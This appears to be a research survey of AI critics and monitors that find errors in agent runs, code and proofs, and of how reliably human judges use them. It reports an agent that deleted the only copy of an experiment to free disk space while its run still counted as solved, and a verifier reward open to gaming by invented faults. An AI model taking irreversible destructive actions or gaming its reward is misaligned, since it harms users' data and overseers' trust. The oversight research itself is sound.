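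If the model overlooks the critical error at the second stage or wrongly marks it as resolved at the fourth, the error will be missing from the list at the fifth. TrajDebug still lets the model choose a step outside the list, but only if the model explains why the listed errors don't account for the failure.

### How often critics name the right step

Qi and colleagues also built a benchmark, TrajErrBench, from 486 failed runs: 400 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench, averaging 29 steps, and 86 coding runs from SWE-Bench Pro, averaging 120. Three annotators labelled each run, and a step counted as critical if at least two of them chose it.

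Agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for coding. The coding figure overstates agreement because the researchers calculated it after dropping 24 of the 110 long coding runs they had annotated. In those 24 runs, more than a fifth of the total, the three annotators each chose a different step, even though they could see the failing tests. The annotators had also seen suggestions from three language models, which may have drawn them towards the same step.

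The researchers combined TrajErrBench with five subsets of the two earlier benchmarks and counted an answer as correct only if it named the exact step. In the table, "alone" means the model read the run and named the critical step directly. The average weights the seven sets equally.

| Critic | Average of seven sets | Customer service | Long coding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajDebug with Qwen3-235B | 34.11% | 52.75% | 24.41% |
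| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 31.29% | 52.50% | 17.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 29.40% | 45.25% | 17.44% |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 25.69% | 42.75% | 17.44% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 19.96% | 41.50% | 10.46% |

TrajDebug beats the best directly prompted model by only one run out of 400 on customer-service tasks and six out of 86 on coding tasks. The comparison with Qwen3-235B alone is more informative, because TrajDebug uses the same model. TrajDebug scores 8.4 points higher on average, so the method seems to let a weaker critic match or slightly beat stronger ones. The experiment doesn't show how much the method would add to a strong model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

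Removing the sorting stage lowered accuracy on the coding runs from 24.4% to 16.3%, slightly below what Qwen3-235B achieved alone. This fits the pilot study, since a list of errors helps little if most of them are harmless, but the drop amounts to only seven runs. Replacing the compressed history with one that cut off the excess text lowered accuracy more, especially on customer service, where it fell from 52.8% to 20%.

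### Long runs and early errors

All these results come from runs short enough for a person to annotate with some care. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 longer failed runs from coding, terminal work, travel planning, everyday services and web browsing. The runs average 156 recorded steps. The critical error typically comes 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of the runs more than 100 steps follow it.

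One of their cases resembles the town report. A travel-planning system recorded the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. The system later checked its budget and corrected a different mistake, in the amount for food and activities, but left the lodging total unchanged. A reader who saw this correction might well trust the total.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the critic, the best of five existing methods identified the exact step in 13.2% of runs. The researchers' own method reached 24.1%. It uses summaries to pick out suspicious steps, then checks the original text of those steps. Where one agent was following another's instructions, it also retrieves those instructions to check whether the error was already in them. The improvement is clear in the full test, but when the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, none of the differences was large enough to rule out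 chance.

Stronger models helped somewhat. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right step 17% of the time when it read the whole run at once and 30% with the new method. Kimi K3 reached 31.5% with the same method, the highest score in the comparison.

The same five existing methods had scored between 30% and 36% on Who&When, where runs are much shorter. Zhang and colleagues caution that the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so the drop in scores doesn't measure the effect of length. Within LongRCA Bench, every method did best on the shortest group of runs, but accuracy didn't fall steadily as runs got longer. Zhang and colleagues' own method scored 18.6% on the second-longest group and 23.6% on the longest.

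Human annotators had trouble with these runs too. Two people who independently labelled the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts reviewed disagreements, and the team discarded 60 of 1,200 runs, so the final labels should be better than a single annotator's. Even so, a critic marked wrong may sometimes have named a step that a competent person would have chosen. An accuracy of 24% is poor, but it is probably fairer to compare it with something nearer 40% than 100%.

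Wang and colleagues tested their critic, TrajAudit, on the 102 clean coding failures in RootSE. TrajAudit hides most of the command output and lets the model open hidden passages when it needs them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it identified the exact step of the error in 52% of the runs, against 30.4% for the best existing methods. The error's position in the run may matter as much as the run's length. Across the models they tried, accuracy was 19–26% when the error was in the first fifth of the run and 54–57% when it was near the middle.

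A proposed explanation for why early mistakes are harder to locate is that they leave no turning point. If an agent misreads the task at the start, every later step follows from the misreading, so there is no earlier sound work to compare it with, as there is when the mistake comes in the middle of a run. Of TrajAudit's wrong answers, 81% named a step that was too late, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. The critic tended to choose the step where a flawed plan first appeared in the code, or where its effects became obvious.

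This pattern is troubling for oversight because misreading the task can ruin an entire run. A simple possible remedy, which Wang and colleagues didn't test, is for the critic to compare the agent's first statement of the task with the actual instructions before looking for a local cause.

### When nobody knows that the run failed

The tests described so far contain only failed runs, so the critic can assume there is an error to find. Some critics get far more help. TrajAudit, for example, receives the test code and the output of the failed test, and uses them to guess which phase of the work went wrong before it reads the run. Without that guess, its accuracy fell from 52% to 34.3%.

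Qi and colleagues' annotation process also suggests how much such information helps. The language models that made suggestions to the annotators had the full task specification and the details of the failure. GPT-5.4's suggestions matched the final labels in 55.8% of the coding runs under those conditions, but it named the right step in 10.5% when it had only the run and was told that the run had failed. Part of this gap may be due to annotators following the suggestions, but a critic clearly has an easier job when it knows which test failed.

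An overseer deciding whether to accept an agent's work usually lacks this information, unlike a developer debugging a failed test. The overseer needs the critic most when a failed run looks successful.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested critics under conditions closer to the overseer's. Its benchmark, Traverse, contains 1,423 agent runs from software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and biological data analysis. People marked the first mistake in 885 of the runs and marked none in the other 538. The critic isn't told whether a run contains a mistake and, as in ProcessBench, must name the first wrong step if there is one.

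The table shows results for three of the six models on the software engineering runs. The first two columns cover only runs that contain a mistake, and the last two show how well the critic distinguished flawed runs from clean ones.

| Critic | Exact step | Within three steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 60.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 60.9% | 82.0% |
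| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 66.0% | 31.7% |

No model found the exact step in more than a third of the flawed runs in software engineering or computer use. The best result on the biology runs was 63.2%, but those runs were short, and only 38 of them contained a mistake.

Rahman and colleagues' detection scores are weaker evidence than they appear for their conclusion that detecting a mistake is much easier than locating it. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69.9% for software engineering and 88.2% for computer use. But about half of the software runs and three quarters of the computer-use runs contain a mistake, so a critic that flagged every run without reading it would score about 67.5% and 85.7%. GPT-5.5 was the only model that beat that baseline on software, by about two points. Detection was clearly better than indiscriminate flagging only on the biology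 runs.

False alarms matter more when flawed runs are rarer. GPT-5.5's scores imply that it flagged about 55% of the clean software runs. If it checked 100 runs, ten of them flawed, and performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 58. Eight of those would be flawed, and it would name the right step in about two of the eight.

Traverse also has weaknesses as a test of decisive errors, because its task is to find the first mistake. The researchers drew the benchmark from a larger collection of 2,518 runs, of which 1,122 contained a first mistake. Agents still solved the task in 343 of those 1,122 runs, so the first mistake in those runs was not decisive. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point that annotators could mark. Some of the paper's counts also disagree. For example, it reports 600 software engineering runs in the benchmark but only 565 in the larger collection,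 so small differences between its figures deserve little weight.

For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 runs, 472 of which succeeded. A step gets +1 if it helps, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable exploration that achieves little. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated part of the task.

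Even the successful runs contained wrong steps, from about 4% of steps in one group of tasks to 14% in another, so a run with a few errors may still be acceptable. Fan and colleagues also found that a weak agent could have a high share of correct steps because it gave up early, before it could make many errors that followed from earlier ones. Both findings are reasons not to judge a run by its number of errors. The critics they tested leaned towards calling steps correct and had trouble telling harmless exploration from error, a distinction that matters to readers who want to avoid nitpicks.

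Decisive errors, by definition, also exclude harm in runs that succeed. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build passed its check, so the run counted as solved. The deletion was therefore not a decisive error, because correcting it could not have turned a failed run into a solved one. Depending on which model judged the runs, their audit found between 3 and 14 solved runs in which the agent had taken an irreversible destructive action. A critic that looks only for errors that would change the official result would miss all of these actions.

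### Whether a near miss is useful

Exact-step accuracy may understate how much a critic helps. In LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues' method came within five steps of the labeled step in 37.4% of runs and matched it exactly in 24.1%. TrajAudit came within three steps in 65.7% and matched exactly in 52%.

How much reading this saves depends on the length of each step. Steps in RootSE average about 5,600 characters, so a whole run is roughly 48,000 words and a window of seven steps is about 6,500. Roughly three quarters of the window is command output, and someone who skipped it could read the agent's reasoning and actions in seven or eight minutes. This saves a lot of reading, but only when the error is inside the window. With the LongRCA method, a reader would search eleven steps and miss the marked cause in more than 60% of the runs.

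Distance in steps is also a poor measure of whether the reader would understand the failure. In the airline case, steps 23 and 27 are both two steps from the decisive error. A critic that named step 27, where the agent tried to carry out the forbidden upgrade, could still give the right reason, but one that named step 23, where the agent again left out the insurance fee, would be describing a different error. Naming step 33 would be worse, since the reader would try to fix the payment when the plan itself was impossible.

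Wang and colleagues therefore also checked explanations, using a language model to compare each critic's explanation with the annotators'. When it read each whole run at once, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the exact step in 24.5% of runs but gave a matching explanation in 42.4%, so it must often have explained the failure correctly while naming the wrong step. The reverse also happened, since TrajAudit with Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right step in 55.9% of runs but explained the failure correctly in only 45.9%.

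A critic that names a step close to the decisive error and explains the error correctly would probably serve most readers well, particularly if they know that critics tend to pick a step that is too late and that they should check earlier ones. Without the right explanation, readers might fix a symptom instead of the cause. None of these studies tested how human readers used the findings.

### Whether diagnoses improve later runs

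Qi and colleagues had an agent, GLM-5.1, attempt customer-service and coding tasks. For each failure, TrajDebug wrote advice based on the error it had identified, and the agent retried the task with that advice in its instructions. Average success rose from 78.1% to 88.9%.

Most of this rise had little to do with TrajDebug's particular method. When the same critic model simply read the failed run and wrote advice, average success reached 87.3%. The percentages imply that 57 tasks failed at first, and that retries succeeded on 28 of them with TrajDebug's advice and on 24 with the simpler advice. The experiment did not test retries without advice. Only failed tasks were retried, so the score could hardly have fallen, and some retries would have succeeded by luck alone. The method tested here also requires knowing which runs failed.

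A second experiment is more convincing because the advice had to work on tasks that the critic hadn't seen. The researchers collected advice from failures on a third of the tasks, then gave all of it to the agent for the other two thirds. Success rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, or about ten more tasks solved out of 176. With advice from either of the two simpler methods, the agent solved about two more tasks, and it did slightly worse on some kinds of task than it had without advice. The numbers are small, and each score seems to come from a single round of attempts.

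Rahman and colleagues used a critic to choose between finished runs. They trained a small model, Scout, to label every step of a run as correct or wrong. For flawed runs, part of its reward was the share of correct steps it accepted multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught. Like the ProcessBench score, this product is zero for a critic that accepts every step.

Scout picked which of several attempts at each task was most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the attempts it picked succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those picked by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, Scout's picks succeeded 78% of the time, only 1.2 percentage points more than single attempts by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

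This shows that a critic can improve results without anyone knowing in advance which runs failed. But Scout based these choices on its overall confidence in each run, so the choices don't depend on naming the right step. Rahman and colleagues say that Scout also locates first mistakes better than much larger models, but they give no figures for this in their results tables.

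## Training experiments: critics that report fewer false errors

Rahman and colleagues could train Scout, their critic of agent runs, by comparing its label for each step with a person's. A critic that describes errors in words is harder to train, because someone has to decide whether each description is true. The critic learns to report every possible error if the reward depends only on catching errors, and very little if the penalty for false findings is too large.

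OpenAI's CriticGPT, published in June 2024, was an early attempt to strike this balance on real data. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained it, a GPT-4 model, to review code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

### Bugs inserted on purpose

Contractors took ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, added a subtle bug to each and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In one example, the original function made several separate empty lists. The altered version made several references to one list, so a change made through one would appear in all of them. To keep the bugs hard to find, contractors checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this.

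The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

- whether it pointed out the inserted bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it contained at least one nitpick
- whether it contained at least one invented problem
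- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, compared with the others.

A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings. Training then made the critic more likely to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. False findings therefore affected training only through the overall rating. When giving that rating, contractors were instructed to favour critiques that were accurate, complete, concise and free of nitpicks.

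Contractors rated critiques more reliably when they knew where the bug was. They agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned the described bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems. Without a bug description, they often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

Inserted bugs also had the disadvantage of differing from the mistakes that models make. CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Training on inserted errors can therefore make a critic less likely to report types of error that nobody inserted.

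### Choosing how many problems to highlight

CriticGPT's critiques quote passages from the code, called highlights, and comment on each. After training, McAleese and colleagues added a search that runs whenever the critic reviews something. The search makes the critic begin a highlight and samples four continuations. It keeps the two with the highest reward scores, makes the critic add another highlight to each, and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, four from the first round and eight from each of the others. It picks the one with the highest value of

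reward score + modifier × number of highlights.

Suppose critique A has a reward score of 2.0 and two highlights, while critique B has a score of 1.4 and five highlights. With a modifier of 0.1, A gets 2.2 and B gets 1.9, so the search picks A. With a modifier of 0.3, A gets 2.6 and B gets 2.9, so it picks B. The two tie at 0.2, where B's three extra highlights make up for its lower score.

The team could change the modifier without retraining the critic. Across the settings tested, CriticGPT averaged between two and five highlights, and the team used four for most results. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more nitpicks and more invented problems. Without the search, CriticGPT made few false findings, but on ChatGPT's own mistakes it could be less thorough than a ChatGPT given the same task without critic training.

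The modifier adds the same amount for a misleading variable name as for a security hole, unlike the expected-value rule for reporting findings. Only the reward model's score can reflect the difference between them, and that model was trained on ratings of whole critiques.

### CriticGPT alone and with a human reviewer

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons on code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. The test on ChatGPT's own mistakes included only those that a contractor had already noticed, so it provides little evidence about mistakes that people usually miss.

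The human reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes per critique and could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. They describe the reviewers as typical of the contractors who worked on ChatGPT rather than the best people available.

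The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

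These two figures don't measure the same thing, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If the critic reported a problem in a quarter of all the answers, those with confirmed problems would also make up 6% of the total. The critiques may also have swayed some of the contractors. Still, the result shows that a critic can identify answers worth checking again, even on kinds of task it wasn't trained on.

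Contractors working with CriticGPT did best at avoiding false findings without losing real ones. They received forms containing CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete, and they could add their own. They often deleted comments but added them less often. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, but they invented more than contractors working without it, presumably because they left in some of its false findings.

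One published critique shows what the contractors had to sort through. The code was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so a folder with a similar name would also pass. CriticGPT found this security hole. It also objected that the code could only read files and that it printed error messages, calling both possible security risks. McAleese and colleagues say it overstated these other issues.

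In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two programs correctly solved a competition problem, without running either. Critiques of both programs didn't help them significantly. The team had sampled many solutions to find pairs hard enough to challenge people, while an early version of the critic had only one attempt at each. They suspect the critic had too little computation to find such errors.

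Their experiments also complicate OpenAI's 2022 finding that models were better at recognizing flawed answers than at explaining the flaws. The team trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics described the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A model may therefore be able to point out a fault even when it fails to classify the work as flawed.

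The code in all these tests was short. The altered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens, and the critic could not look through a project with many files. The team also did not study bugs spread over many lines. They say that nitpicks and invented bugs remained quite common, although training had reduced them. Their published rates count critiques with at least one such finding. A critique with five invented bugs therefore counts the same as a critique with one, so the rates don't measure the critic's precision.

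They also didn't know which setting of the modifier was best for training ChatGPT. Finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

### A right score for a wrong reason

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took up the same problem in mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close it came:

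1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

This reward has a serious weakness, because it ignores the list of faults. If an expert gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gives it 0 gets the full reward even if it invented the fault. It could learn to recognize bad proofs by their general style and invent faults in them each time.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues also had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. The verifier's reward became its score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, or zero if the analysis was in the wrong format.

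The table applies the rules in the meta-verifier's instructions to four possible analyses of an example proof that has one fatal gap and an expert score of 0.

| Analysis | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0, names the real gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 0, names only an invented error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 0, names the gap and an invented error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
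| Gives 1, reports no faults | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the meta-verifier, the first three analyses would all receive a reward of 1. With it, adding one invented error to a correct analysis halves the reward, so a verifier gains no reward by inventing errors. Because the ratings are multiplied, an accurate score cannot compensate for an entirely false reason.

The last row also shows that the meta-verifier doesn't check for missed errors. Its instructions require it to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Only the score reward discourages missed errors, and once the score is right, the list of errors doesn't affect that reward. A verifier that finds one fatal error and overlooks three others can still earn the full score reward. One fatal error is enough to reject a proof, but the proof's author will need to know about the other three.

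On a held-out set of proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier rated this quality, and training had rewarded the verifier for analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly. The ratings would have risen even if the verifier had only learned to report faults that the meta-verifier accepts, whether or not they were real. New expert ratings would show whether the verifier reported fewer false faults, but Shao and colleagues don't report any. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that it did, though the reward does remove one incentive to report false faults.

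### Labelling proofs without experts

As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder to find and experts took longer to label them. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a procedure that uses the same two kinds of check:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times, independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model makes several meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
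3. The procedure looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

The majority vote decides whether a reported fault is real, regardless of how many analyses found it, so the procedure can keep a report of a subtle error that most analyses missed.

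However, all the analyses come from one model. If the verifier can't detect a certain kind of error, every analysis will miss it, no matter how many are checked. The proof will get a score of 1, and the next round of training will train the verifier to mark such proofs correct. The procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

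The proof-writing model was also trained to assess its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to rate them correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the accuracy of the model's assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof with an accurate explanation of its flaws earned 0.24, while the same proof rated as perfect earned nothing.

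With a large amount of computation, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the meta-verifier. The results suggest that the verifier is good enough to guide a search for correct proofs, but they don't show how often a reader could trust a single finding, since a search that makes thousands of checks can succeed despite many false findings.

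### Reviewing an error report before acting on it

A developer can also have a critique checked without training a new model. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) describe a pipeline in which an existing model writes a proof, reports any errors it finds and revises the proof. The report separates critical errors, which break the logic of the proof, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. The pipeline also includes a review of the report, so that the model doesn't rewrite a sound argument because of a false finding.

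Fixing a justification gap may take only another paragraph, while fixing a critical error may mean starting the proof again. These two categories don't quite match the distinction between decisive and harmless errors, because a gap can hide a false claim on which the whole proof depends. Sun's strict verification method has a similar review stage, and it still rejected some valid proofs for leaving out what specialists take for granted.

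### Whether judging a critique is easier than writing one

All these methods assume that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader version of this assumption with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions covering mathematics, reading and reasoning.

Some participants answered the questions directly. Others read two such answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third group also read two critiques, judged those and then answered. On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% for direct answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. Accuracy rose at each level in all five subjects. Time per person fell slightly or stayed about the same in most subjects, but fell from nearly 18 minutes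 to about 10 on Chinese reading.

But someone at the third level benefits from the work of four other people. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the results with simple votes that took about the same total effort. In mathematics, a vote among five direct answers was right 81.8% of the time, and a vote among three critiques was right 86.6% of the time. The critique of critiques beat the critique vote by four points. In the other four subjects, where one question is worth about 1.6 points, the margin was zero to 2.6 points. So most of the benefit seems to come from having several people look at a question, and the evidence that judging critiques adds more is weak.

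In another experiment, people judged answers from two Qwen2.5 models to questions that the models answered better than the people did. On hard mathematics, people alone were right 43.8% of the time and the larger model 63.3%. People who read two of the model's answers were right 68.8% of the time, and those who also read its critiques 70.3%. Adding a further level of critique lowered this to 65.6%. Accuracy also fell at that level in two of the other three comparisons, though all the changes amounted to between one and five questions.

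Models gained much less than people from reading critiques. Across a range of models, those that judged earlier answers or critiques mostly struggled to beat their own first answers. The results for Qwen2.5-14B as a critic partly explain why. It was right 98.4% of the time when both answers it read were right, 55.5% when only one was right, and 1.1% when both were wrong. It mostly repeated a shared answer and did little better than chance when the answers conflicted. These models are now old, but a system in which one model checks another's critique depends on the checker telling right answers from wrong ones, which Qwen2.5-14B could barely do.

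The study scored participants only on whether they chose the right answer. They could do that without identifying what was wrong with the other options, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether people can tell a real error from an invented one.

### Critiques made worse on purpose

Researchers can find out which qualities of a critique matter most by damaging good critiques in controlled ways and training on the results. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with descriptions of short videos. A model drafted a description, a trained expert critiqued it, and the model used the critique to write a new version. The expert kept revising the critique until the new version was accurate, so vague complaints were of little use.

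The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the critiques by making them inaccurate, incomplete or unconstructive. If the original was "the man is wearing black, not white", the inaccurate version might be "the man is wearing blue, not white", and the unconstructive version might say only that the man is not wearing white. An incomplete version left out a necessary correction.

They trained a video model on each set and tested it on three tasks. The caption and critique scores measure how closely the model's wording matched the reference texts. The middle column shows how often the model preferred the corrected description to the draft. Guessing would give 50%.

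| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Chose the better description | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Human, before a second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Human, after a second check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |

Inaccurate critiques did the most harm, but the experiment can't establish that a false finding is worse than a missed error. Replacing a true point with a false one also removes a correction, so those critiques were incomplete as well. The inaccurate set also added false points to critiques that had rightly found nothing wrong, while the incomplete set left such critiques unchanged. The experiment does show that accuracy, completeness and an explanation of how to fix the fault all matter.

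The critiques here were examples for the model to learn from, so a false finding taught it to make false findings. This result doesn't conflict with the argument that critics used in training should prefer false alarms to missed errors, because that argument concerns a critic that approves or rejects a model's attempts.

The last two rows of the table suggest that checking critiques is worthwhile even when experts write them. Cen and colleagues accepted only the top 3% of more than 600 applicants and trained them for a month, yet having a second person review and correct their critiques still made a large difference. The project paid bonuses to critics whose work contained no errors and to reviewers who made valid corrections. DeepSeek built a similar incentive into its reward.

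### Reading the same work again

A team that can't retrain its critic can run it more than once. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of extra readings. A model wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept those that passed the tests the model had seen. A function counted as defective if it failed a set of hidden tests. A model from a different company read 110 defective functions and 150 correct ones, and a function counted as flagged if any reading reported a fault serious enough to block the function.

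One reading caught 10.7% of the defective functions. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. The eighth reading still added almost two percentage points. Twenty pooled readings from three groups of models caught 48.2% of the defective functions and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

If every defective function had a 10.7% chance of detection at each reading, eight independent readings would have caught about 60% of them, twice the actual figure. Defects in some functions were evidently much harder to detect than in others, and later readings often caught the same defects as earlier ones.

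Dong drew the functions from a collection of 110 defective and 910 correct ones. At the measured rates, eight readings would flag about 33 defective functions and 146 correct ones in the full collection, so about 18% of the flags would be right. Pooling 20 readings would flag about 53 defective functions and 328 correct ones, and 14% of the flags would be right. The difference between the rates at which the critic flags defective and correct functions, called J in the theory of imperfect checkers, also falls slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12. The extra readings therefore find more defects but don't make the critic better at telling defective functions from correct ones.

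Part of the shortfall in recall may come from the tests. Fifty-seven of the defective functions went unflagged in all 20 readings. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written specification didn't determine what the function should do, so a careful critic might have been unable to tell that it would fail the hidden tests. The figure of 44 is provisional because Dong had no human raters and one of the AI raters had also run the research.

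Better instructions sometimes helped more than extra readings. In a test on scientific code, each program carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, eight readings flagged 87.7% of defective programs and 68.7% of correct ones. Many of the false findings arose because the instructions didn't make clear what each program was for, and some objected that a single step didn't solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the instructions to name the step as the thing to deliver, the same model reading the same code flagged 72.8% of defective programs and 36.0% of correct ones. J, the difference between the two rates, rose from 0.19 to 0.37.

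When a critic flags supposedly correct work, the flag is sometimes right. In a separate study of reported scientific results, the critic flagged 12 of 74 reports that Dong had built to be error-free. Dong read each flag and found that eight described real mistakes in how the reports had been put together. A team that counts false findings without reading them may blame the critic for mistakes in its own test.

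### Major errors in a sentence or two

A critic can also report fewer false errors by attempting less. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to advise larger coding agents as the agents worked. Every five or ten steps, the critic read the run so far and reported only major errors, such as repeating a failed command or relying on an unsupported assumption. For each, it gave one or two sentences of guidance, without code or commands.

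The two critics first learned by imitating Claude Opus 4.6. Afterwards, a model judge rated only 29% of a sample of the smaller critic's guidance as both correct and specific, compared with 67% for Opus. Another 53% pointed in the right direction but was too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong next steps. In a second stage, the smaller critic wrote ten critiques at each point, a judge picked the best and worst for correctness and clarity, and the researchers trained the critic to favour the best over the worst.

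With the best trained critic for each of six agents, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified rose by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. The agents were fairly weak and had solved 3% to 22% of the tasks alone. Part of the gain probably came from the system reminding agents to submit their work before they ran out of steps, rather than from finding errors. GLM-4.7-Flash had submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs on its own. A small untrained critic raised its success rate by 8.2 points, and training that critic increased the gain to 14.2 points.

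The first stage of training reduced the share of the 8-billion-parameter critic's outputs that contained invented commands, with no basis in the agent's run, from 19.3% to zero. Before training, nearly every error the critic reported was that the agent had failed to verify its work. These reports sometimes distracted agents that were doing well.

The evidence that brevity itself helps is slight. The researchers trained another critic on longer critiques that included code and commands. One agent solved 12.6% of the 500 tasks with this critic and 13.8% with the brief one, a difference of six tasks. Another agent solved 24.6% with the longer critiques and 25.2% with the brief ones, a difference of three tasks.

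When Opus was the critic, the agent Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the tasks with detailed advice and 26.8% with brief advice. Gandhi and colleagues looked at 50 runs and found that detailed advice worked better because agents often copied the critic's code. In 23 of the runs with detailed advice, more than 30% of the lines in the final solution came directly from the critic, compared with one run with brief advice. When Opus suggested several fixes without choosing between them, the agent tended to pick a wrong one and present it confidently.

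## Experiments with judges: unaided, assisted and short of time

A judge can reach the wrong verdict even when a critic reports the right error, because the judge still has to read the finding, check it and act on it. To know how much a critic helps the judge, we first need to know how well people find errors alone. Medical journals have tested this by planting errors in papers and sending the papers to their reviewers.

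### Planted errors in medical papers

The fullest results come from *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), which analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent every reviewer all three over the course of the study. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article that criticizes peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper.

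On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. They most often found biased randomization, which means that something other than chance decided which patients received which treatment. This error can invalidate a trial's main comparison. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the papers identified it, but among the others the figure was below 40% for every paper, so most of the reviewers who would have let a paper through did not report it.

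Several reviewers do better than one, but perhaps not by enough. If three reviewers each had an independent 40% chance of finding the biased randomization, all three would miss it 22% of the time.

Earlier tests gave similar results. Schroter and colleagues describe one in which researchers added 10 major and 13 minor errors to a manuscript and sent it to 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, who missed many of the errors. In another, the *BMJ* added eight weaknesses to a paper it had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, mainly to see whether they did better work if they didn't know the authors' names or had to sign their reports. Richard Smith, the editor at the time, later put the number of reviewers at 300 and wrote that none had spotted more than five of the errors.

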